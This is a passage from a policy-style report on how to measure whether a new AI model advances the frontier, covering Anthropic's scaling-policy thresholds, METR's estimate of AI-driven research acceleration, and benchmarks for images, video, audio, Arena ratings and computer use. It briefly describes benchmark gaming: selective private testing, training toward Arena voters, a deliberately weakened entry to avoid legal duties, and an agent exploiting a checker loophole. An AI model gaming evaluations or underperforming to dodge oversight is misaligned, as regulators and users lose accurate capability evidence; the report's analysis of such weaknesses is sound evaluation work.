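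Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines effective compute by results. If a model performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold. A developer could achieve this by using four times as much compute, or by using twice as much with methods that are twice as efficient. The unit has a clear meaning, and a developer can track it during training. But calculating it requires knowing how performance rises with compute, which outsiders usually don't know, and Anthropic called the measurement an open research question.

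Time is the easiest unit to explain, but it depends on two choices about the trend. One is whether to measure the lead from the trend or from the previous best model. If the previous best model was exactly on the invented trend and came out six months earlier, the trend accounts for 7.5 points of the new model's 10-point lead, so the new model is only two months ahead of the trend.

The other choice is which years to use for the trend. On Epoch's index, scores rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about 10 points a year, and another 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra therefore equals six months of progress at the older rate and three at the newer one. Both rates are crude because each uses only two models.

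### Margins in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts measured sudden leaps in many technologies in units of time. It wanted to know how common large leaps are and whether anything predicts them, partly to judge how likely they are in AI (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). The researchers collected around ninety suggested leaps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They then compared advances with the earlier trend on some measure of performance.

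The investigation covered 37 trends. Ten events each clearly advanced a trend by more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and another five advanced one by between ten and a hundred years.

No AI model would count as frontier if the margin had to be this large. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are only 48 points apart on Epoch's index. At 10 points a year, Fable 5.2 would have been less than five years early even if it had come out the day after GPT-4. The method is still useful for AI if the margin is measured in months, because it specifies which trend a new model has to beat.

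### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic has used a margin to decide when a model needs a full set of safety tests. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met this description if it satisfied either of two conditions:

- It performed better on automated tests in risky areas by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
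- Six months' worth of finetuning and other improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it could not precisely estimate the effect of those improvements. The official responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

The policy doesn't explain why it uses a factor of four. In a later version, Anthropic used ninefold growth a year as an illustrative rate. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the two conditions would have required new assessments about equally often. The fourfold threshold was fairly low, which was suitable because crossing it led only to more testing.

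Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included the two-stage assessment in May 2025, but Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version in February. Under the edition in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, each covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so this part of the policy is now as vague as Partnership on AI's definition. The vagueness is less serious because the next Risk Report still covers any model released without a separate analysis.

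The 2026 policy does set a numerical margin, but for the pace of progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

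Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out unclear wording. "Double" is easy to misread when growth is exponential. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold, which is two years' normal growth in one. Growing 18-fold would be only about a third faster than normal.

### A jump or a steeper trend

A model can be far above the trend because it is exceptional or because the whole field has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. It uses four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, a maths index, the length of task that models can complete, and a programming test called WeirdML V2. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months.

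Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on all the measures except WeirdML V2. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, although only about a year of earlier data was available. The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check answers, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

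A regulator could use the same method on a single new model by predicting its score from earlier models and comparing the prediction with the actual score. If such predictions are typically wrong by four points, a model that scores three points above its prediction is unremarkable, while one that scores ten points above deserves a closer look. This bases the margin on past data, though the data would have to include enough models to show how large a typical error is.

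Companies have begun to publish estimates of this kind, but mostly for the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports two from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in one for a Haiku model. A faster pace doesn't show whether the new model is ahead of the trend, because the model could be exactly on a steeper trend line.

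### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed study of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

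The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the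 evidence METR found most informative.

A one-off jump is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz accepts that, among released models alone, there is a case that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models in METR's data make that case much harder to defend. There could also have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted quite well. The distinction matters for a frontier definition because a jump would make Mythos exceptional, whereas a steeper slope would not single out any model.

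The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. The pace of the whole field roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but OpenAI drove that change, and Anthropic's own pace doubled only in late 2025. So the field did not speed up twice, and Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning methods later than OpenAI did. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now.

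Whatever the cause, the 1.4 figure is more useful than the 1.9 for a definition based on the state of the art, because a company can double its own pace while catching up with a rival without moving the frontier. Even the 1.4 figure needs care. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the two figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

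### When an estimate is close to the line

Anthropic's doubling threshold shows that a precise margin can be hard to apply. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. In the private version, the company also said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

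Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule with a numerical margin should specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 fails the test if the whole interval must be above 2, but passes if only part of it must be. The central estimate of 1.9 narrowly fails. If the rule triggers extra testing, it makes sense to act when the margin is plausibly met, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

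Even a numerical threshold requires judgement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that she concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The policy ties this threshold to the bar for a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* had described as very high. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

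### Whether steady progress can be a paradigm shift

If "significant" means far above the trend, steady progress can never qualify, however fast it is. Suppose every new record-holder were exactly on a line rising 19 points a year on Epoch's index. None would be ahead of the trend, so none would count as significant, even though in two and a half years the field would advance by as much as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

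*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* draws a similar distinction between a sudden break and fast, continuous change. Its example is world economic output, which fits a hyperbolic curve over the last 10,000 years. A farmer from the year 1000 would find the modern economy unrecognisable, even though the curve has no sudden break between then and now.

"Paradigm-shifting" could instead refer to a change in how developers build models. Reasoning models are a good candidate, since they brought new training methods and a new way of using compute. Epoch's results suggest that much of their effect came after the first jump, through faster improvement from one model to the next. Testing each model at release would have detected the jump but not the faster improvement that followed. The label therefore combines a new method with a large lead, and a regulator can measure only the lead on a capability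 scale.

### Many small steps

Frequent releases make this problem worse. On the invented index that rises 15 points a year, a company that releases one model a year gains 15 points each time, which exceeds a ten-point margin over the previous best. A company that releases a model every month gains 1.25 points each time and never exceeds the margin, although both companies end the year with the same score. Most of the monthly gains would also be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

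Actual advances between models can be even smaller. METR's graph includes two unreleased models that dprkay takes to be versions of models Anthropic had already released. Each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks' progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index.

Anthropic's 2024 rule accounted for small advances that add up by comparing each new model with the last one that had been fully assessed. If each release raised effective compute by 50%, the third would have 3.4 times as much as that model and the fourth 5.1 times, so the fourth would trigger a new assessment. If each release raised it by 10%, the fifteenth would trigger one. A rule that compared each model only with the one before it would never trigger an assessment in either case. Partnership on AI's rule for updates has this gap, because it doesn't specify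 which earlier version a provider should use for comparison.

A regulator could define the frontier category by comparing each new model with the best model that has already gone through the strictest practices, and requiring a fixed margin in index points. With a ten-point margin, a new model would qualify about every eight months if the field advanced 15 points a year, and about every four months if it advanced 30. Faster progress would therefore bring more frequent scrutiny. If the margin were measured from the current trend instead, steady progress would never trigger it, however fast.

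The method would sometimes put the strictest duties on a company that had contributed very little. If one developer released a model nine points above the last fully assessed one, and a rival then released a model one point better, only the rival's model would qualify. To avoid this, the regulator could also require a full assessment of the best available model at fixed intervals, as Anthropic now does with its Risk Reports. The nine-point model could then be assessed before a rival overtook it.

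## Measuring advances in images, audio and video

Applying a margin requires a score, and text is the easiest to score because a maths problem has a right answer. For images, audio and video, a regulator has to measure two separate abilities, understanding (answering questions about a picture, recording or clip) and generation (producing one). Researchers can check answers about a photograph against an answer key, but they mostly judge generated pictures by head-to-head votes.

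A company can be first at either understanding or generating media and well behind at the other. In late 2026, OpenAI had the best model on a new test of mostly simple visual questions, but its top video generator was only 14th on Arena, a website where the public votes on AI outputs. Google led Arena's video ranking, but its best image generator was 13th for art. A record in one kind of generation is therefore weak evidence of a record in another, and even weaker evidence of a record in understanding.

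### Answers that don't need the picture

Most tests of image understanding pair a picture with a question and compare the model's response with an answer key. MMMU-Pro, from 2024, does this with university-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images. The score is a percentage, so it is subject to sampling error and saturation.

Another problem with visual tests is that a model can sometimes answer without using the image. For example, "red" is a good guess for the colour of a stop sign in any photo. MMMU-Pro revises an older test, MMMU, by removing the questions that text-only models could answer, raising the number of options from four to as many as ten, and adding a version in which the question is part of the image.

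*HumanSightBench*, a test from November 2026, takes the same precaution. Its designers checked the 2,876 questions for text-only shortcuts and kept only those that people could solve. The strongest of the eight models tested scored only 65.6%, with credit for any question it got right at least once in three tries.

A regulator can test for shortcuts by running a benchmark with and without the images. Suppose a new model scores 80% with the images and 50% without them, while the previous best model scored 70% and 40%. The whole ten-point gain may then come from wider knowledge or better guessing. An advance in vision should widen the gap between a model's two scores.

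*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 17 visual tasks that leave little room for guessing and require a model to keep looking back at different parts of an image, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 had the best result of six models, solving 9 of the 85 problems (11%), but it got nothing right on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three problems. Three people averaged 96.1%. These models are from mid-2026 and have since been replaced by newer ones, but the gap between the record and the human average leaves plenty of room to measure a large advance.

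### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent results. The Google researchers collected social-media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes, identified the skills involved and wrote new questions to test each one. In one question, the model sees a photo of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground that aren't steaming. The exam has 544 questions, of which 316 include an image.

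The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The strictest score counts a family as solved only if the model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The table compares that score with accuracy on a single try.

| Model | One try, all questions | All 16 right, all families | All 16 right, maths and algorithms | All 16 right, vision |
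|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

On single tries the exam is almost saturated, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by one point. The lead is nine points on the strict score and 16 on vision. Requiring consistency therefore makes a nearly saturated benchmark more useful, but it can't remove sampling error. The vision category has only 51 families, and the 95% intervals for the two models' vision scores overlap slightly.

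If a model with 97.8% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it failed only sometimes. Users can reduce the occasional failures by repeating a question and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with questions the model always fails.

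Claude Fable 5.2 scores twice as high on vision as Fable 5.1, a difference well outside the margin of error, and it has the highest score on Epoch AI's general index. But it still scores lower on vision than GPT-6 Astra, an older model, so it did not advance the state of the art on this measure.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the errors, reading one failed answer for each model and question, but a second model from another company classified 72% as perception errors. The results apply to this exam rather than to AI mistakes in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, and 58% of the questions include an image.

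The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying. On the original questions in the final exam, individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. Among the 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on maths and algorithms, at 76%, which is the reverse of the order for models.

Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon far more with text than with images. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A big gain in vision is therefore more likely than a big gain in text to reflect a better model.

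On visual questions that people find easy, the best models of 2026 score 98%, 66% or 11%, depending on which of the three tests is used. Some of the difference comes from the dates of the models and how each test awards credit, and the 98% includes text questions. Much of it comes from the choice of questions. If a regulator's definition named "image understanding" but no benchmark, a provider could pick whichever figure suited it.

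### Video clips and recordings

Video-MME, a benchmark from 2024, has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos that run from 11 seconds to an hour. Long videos test whether a model can connect events that are far apart. Shortcuts are a problem here too, because a model may be able to answer a question about a lecture or news report from the words alone. Video-MME therefore allows testing with and without subtitles. If a model gains five points only with subtitles, it has probably improved at understanding text rather than video.

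Sound has the same difficulty, and *AHELM* (2025) measured it directly. This benchmark, from Stanford University and two partners, combines 16 datasets in ten areas, including speech recognition, reasoning, emotion detection and the safety of a model's replies. The researchers tested 14 models that take audio as input and three simple systems that convert speech to text and pass only the transcript to GPT-4o.

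One of these transcript systems came sixth out of 17, ahead of nine of the audio models. All three did well at detecting emotions in clips from the sitcom *Friends*, because the words alone often revealed them. They ranked in the lower half at detecting sarcasm, which depends on tone of voice, and did poorly at identifying music. A high overall score on such a benchmark can therefore come mostly from good transcription and a strong text model. The sarcasm and music results are better evidence of an advance in listening.

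*AHELM* ranks models by mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another one picked at random on the same measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 0.803 in the first half of 2025. Win rates make it easy to combine tests with different units, but they discard the size of each win, so a model that is slightly ahead on every test gets the same rate as one that is far ahead. They also depend on which models are compared, because adding a few weak models raises the rates of the others.

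Word error rate is better for measuring the size of an advance. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on noisy speech was 3.9%. A successor with a rate of 1.9% would improve by only two percentage points but make about half as many errors. When scores are close to perfect, the proportion of errors removed is a more sensible measure than points gained, and it works for image and video questions too.

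### From votes to ratings

On Arena, which was earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user enters a request, gets outputs from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Counting wins wouldn't give a fair ranking, since a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead gives each model a rating R, and the difference between two ratings determines how often A should beat B:

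Chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, since 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A 200-point lead gives 76%. Epoch's index uses a curve of the same shape, but it compares a model with a test rather than with a rival model.

The two common ways to calculate the ratings are the Elo system and the Bradley–Terry model. Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts the ratings after every vote. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, so it gains a few points when it wins and loses nearly twice as many when it loses. The final Elo ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. Chatbot Arena began with Elo but moved to Bradley–Terry, which fits the ratings to all the votes at once. Many people still call the results "Elo scores".

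Bradley–Terry can rank two models that voters never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C in 76% of votes. This requires consistent preferences, a representative sample of votes, and enough comparisons to link all the models.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating doesn't show how good a model is. One image model could lead another by 100 points whether both drew people with six fingers or both made pictures that nobody could tell from photographs. Percentages of a rating are meaningless for the same reason. The best open video model, MiniMax H3, trails the leader by 85 points, which means that voters should prefer the leader 62% of the time. Arena (2026) lists MiniMax H3 as having "95%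 of the frontier score", which makes the two models sound nearly equal.

Ratings from different sites also aren't comparable. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst has a rating of 1,422 for art on Arena but 1,195 overall on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The two sites have different voters, prompts, settings and competing models.

### How big the leads are

The table converts some recent leads into votes, using the formula above.

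| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | Best image generator for art over the second, November 2026 |
| 27 | 54% | Best video generator over the second, December 2026 |
| 79 | 61% | Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 over its MAI-Image-2.5 |
| 117 | 66% | Best image generator over the second, May 2026 |
| 158 | 71% | Best video generator of December 2026 over the best of December 2025 |

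OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the largest lead over a rival in the table. DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), which copies Arena's data, lists it at 1,388 in late May, a month after its release, and Google's nearest model at 1,271. By 29 November, newer OpenAI models had overtaken GPT Image 2 in Arena's art category, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 had caught up with it. The older GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first in that category, four points ahead of GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst in second.

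The best video rating rose from 1,383 in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) to 1,457 in Arena's May 2026 ranking and 1,541 at the start of December, a rise of 13 or 14 points a month. These ratings are comparable only if the scale hasn't drifted. The drift was probably small, because OpenAI's best video model had 1,356, 1,368 and 1,368 on the same three dates. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash leads by 27 points, about two months of progress, and the second and third models are also from Google.

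With enough votes, as with a very long test, even a trivial lead can be distinguished from chance. In May, ByteDance's video generator led the next model by 22 points, and their error ranges didn't overlap. But a lead of that size implies that voters would prefer ByteDance's model only 53% of the time.

Microsoft describes gains over its own earlier models as major advances. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) calls that model "a step change in quality" over its predecessor. Three months later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) calls a 79-point gain "another significant climb". Neither gain would have counted under a definition that compares each model with the state of the art, because neither model ranked first when it came out.

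Ratings have no fixed maximum, so they don't saturate as percentages do. But they depend on voters noticing a difference. Once two generators both produce convincing photographs, voters choose between them by taste, and a technically better model may not be rated any higher.

A video rating can also reflect sound. Arena lists some models both with and without sound, and voters prefer the versions with sound. Veo 3 ranks 22nd with sound and 26th without, and the faster Veo 3 Fast ranks 19th with sound and 27th without. A silent model with the best pictures could still rank below one with worse pictures and sound.

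### Picking the best of many entries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena's methods in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million votes on 243 models. Their main criticism was that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private Meta models in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image understanding. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

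Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't really differ. It also objects to the paper's simulation of the gain, reported as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and LMArena considers the amount of variation the researchers chose arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after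 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

The operator is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was luck, but a company exploits that kind of luck when it publishes its best score. Each copy's score had an error range of about 21 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that much error, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. That is small compared with GPT Image 2's 117-point lead, but it is most of the current video leader's 27-point lead. A regulator could ignore the problem when a lead is very large, but should wait for more votes when it is small.

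The operator also argues that when the versions do differ, private testing is good because it helps a company find its best model. This is reasonable if "best" means best for Arena's voters. A company can also train a model to please those voters, and more votes don't correct for that. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from the site quoted by Willison (2025). The site said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version needed a separate rating.

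Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result doesn't carry over to the site itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge in place of human voters. The researchers found limited benefits on other tasks, so the experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn the style of a test without improving much elsewhere.

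Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating. If a model collected those votes before release, its rating stays "preliminary" until enough new ones arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues complained that it had quietly dropped 205 of the 243. Companies may still test several versions in private and receive conversation data from those tests. These rules are sensible for a public ranking, but one that triggered legal duties would need stricter rules, partly because a company could enter a deliberately dull version of its model to avoid those duties.

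### Automatic scores

Software can score generated images and video without voters. VBench, introduced in 2023, divides video quality into 16 dimensions, such as whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame, whether motion is smooth, and whether objects appear where the prompt placed them. A separate program scores each dimension. The results are repeatable, and a regulator can compare an old model with a new one on the same prompts, which is harder when the voters change.

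However, a generator can easily score well on any one dimension with useless output. A video in which almost nothing moves scores high on consistency and smoothness, so VBench also measures the amount of motion, and the total score depends on how much weight motion gets. The scoring programs can also miss correct output. If the object detector can't recognise a partly hidden bicycle, a generator gets no credit for drawing one correctly.

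Automatic scores are most useful alongside votes. A model that gains 100 rating points from votes but is no better at following prompts has probably improved mainly in appearance. A model that can now keep track of eight named objects through a long scene has gained an ability, even if voters like its lighting less.

Generated speech and music are harder to place on a public scale. In December 2026 Arena had rankings for agents, chat, code, images and video but none for audio. Testers can measure the clarity of synthetic speech by running it through a transcription program and counting the wrong words, but this doesn't show whether the voice sounds human. Listeners can judge that until they can no longer tell the voice from a real one. After that, they might not notice an important advance, such as copying a person's voice from a shorter recording, so testers would have to measure how long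 a recording the model needs.

### When better video is a new ability

Arena voters judge only which of two clips is better. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, instead tests whether a video generator can solve problems it wasn't trained to solve. The researchers gave Google's Veo models a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video contained the solution. To test maze-solving, for example, they supplied a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

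Such tasks test understanding and generation together, because the model shows that it has understood the maze by drawing the way out. They also have right answers, so a video is judged by whether the circle follows the path without passing through a wall, regardless of how good it looks.

The researchers tried 62 tasks informally and measured seven more carefully, using 18,384 videos in all. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, released about half a year apart, was large on several:

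- On small mazes, with five squares on each side, Veo 3 found a valid path in at least one of ten tries 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2.
- When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number in up to 93% of cases with ten tries. Veo 2 did about as well as chance.
- On visual analogies, Veo 3 could complete patterns that involved a change of colour or size. Both models did worse than chance on reflections and rotations.

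Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models are on course to become general-purpose vision models, much as language models replaced separate programs for translation and summarising. They argue that their results are a lower bound on the models' abilities, since a better prompt might succeed where theirs failed. In one task, changing the prompt moved the success rate by up to 64 percentage points.

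The standard for success is generous, however. The researchers made 12 videos for each of the 62 informal tasks, judged the results themselves and took any success as a sign of the ability. The exam by Kelly and colleagues is much stricter, and one failure in 16 attempts fails the whole family. An ability that appears once in 12 tries is worth knowing about, especially if it is dangerous, because a user can keep trying, but people can't yet rely on it. A frontier definition should state which standard it uses, since the same model could count as a major advance under the generous one and as no advance under the strict one.

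Veo also may not have solved every problem itself, because Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before Veo makes the video. The researchers accept that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve three of the key tasks from the image, including the mazes, so the video model is the more likely source of those solutions. Results on the other tasks should be credited to the combined system.

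Whether Veo 3 advanced the state of the art depends on what it is compared with. It was far better than Veo 2, but on most individual tasks other tools were as good or better. It scored 0.77 for finding the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialised program, although some of its outlines lost marks for including details that the human annotators had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on small mazes when it received them as text. Veo 3's advance was in generality, the range of tasks that one video generator could attempt without special training, and a regulator who compared the scores task by task would miss it.

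The same tests could separate the two kinds of progress in later models. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is rated 177 points above Veo 3.1, so voters should prefer it about 73% of the time, but the votes don't measure whether it is better at mazes or can now handle rotations. A regulator could find out by giving each new top-rated model the seven measured tasks, with fresh images, a fixed number of tries and the prompt rewriter turned off. If the scores stayed flat while the rating rose, the new model would mostly be making better-looking video. If it began to pass tasks that every earlier video model had failed, such as planning how to get a sofa through a small door, there would be a good case for calling that a new capability. Whether the plan would work for a robot would need a separate test.

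## Measuring advances in action on computers and by robots

Tests of action on computers and by robots score the result, which depends on much more than the model. An agent that has to click through a spreadsheet cell by cell may fail at a job it could do easily by running a script. It may also fail because it lacks permission to open a folder, runs out of time or steps, or encounters a website that has changed since the last test.

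Mistakes also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 67% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a large gain in ability. An early failure can also hide an agent's ability to do the rest of a task. An agent that can't log in to a bank's website may score zero on a bookkeeping task, even if it would have done the bookkeeping perfectly.

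### Tests of computer use

OSWorld, from 2024, gives a model a working desktop computer and 369 tasks that typically take a person about two minutes each. In 2025, people could do about 73% of the tasks and the best systems a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a corrected version of the test by August 2026, which leaves little room to measure a large advance.

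*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these short requests with 108 longer jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through an email inbox and a bank account. It also has to adapt when a new email changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A program that knows only certain facts plays the user. The designers run their own copies of 31 websites so that every agent sees the same pages.

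The test deals with early failures by awarding partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. This helps only if later parts of a job don't depend on earlier ones. Software checks most of the results, and an AI judge accounts for about 12% of the total score. The designers also looked for loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the software checks only the stops along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

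| Test | Model or system | Score | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Whole tasks |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Whole tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | Whole tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | Parts of tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Parts of tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Parts of tasks |

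The last two scores come from OpenAI, which doesn't label them as partial scores. They almost certainly are, because Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of completed tasks is unpublished. A partial score can be much higher than the completion rate. Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the available credit but finished only a fifth of the tasks, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it left unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's seven-point gain could mean that it finishes more tasks, or that it gets further before failing. A customer would care much more about finished tasks, so a regulator should ask for both the partial score and the completion rate.

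Opus 4.8 also scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, four times its completion rate on the newer test. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difference to the demands of long tasks. Agents click and write code well, but they forget constraints, miss messages that arrive partway through, and guess when they should ask. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. A record on the newer test is therefore better evidence that a model can complete a whole job than a record on OSWorld-Verified.

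With 108 tasks, a score near 20% has a standard error of about four points. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%, so a regulator comparing only the totals couldn't rule out luck as the reason for Opus 4.8's lead. GPT-5.5 also used less than a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.8.

Other tests cover more kinds of work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, and WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix clicking, typed commands, code and web browsing.

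### How METR fits a time horizon

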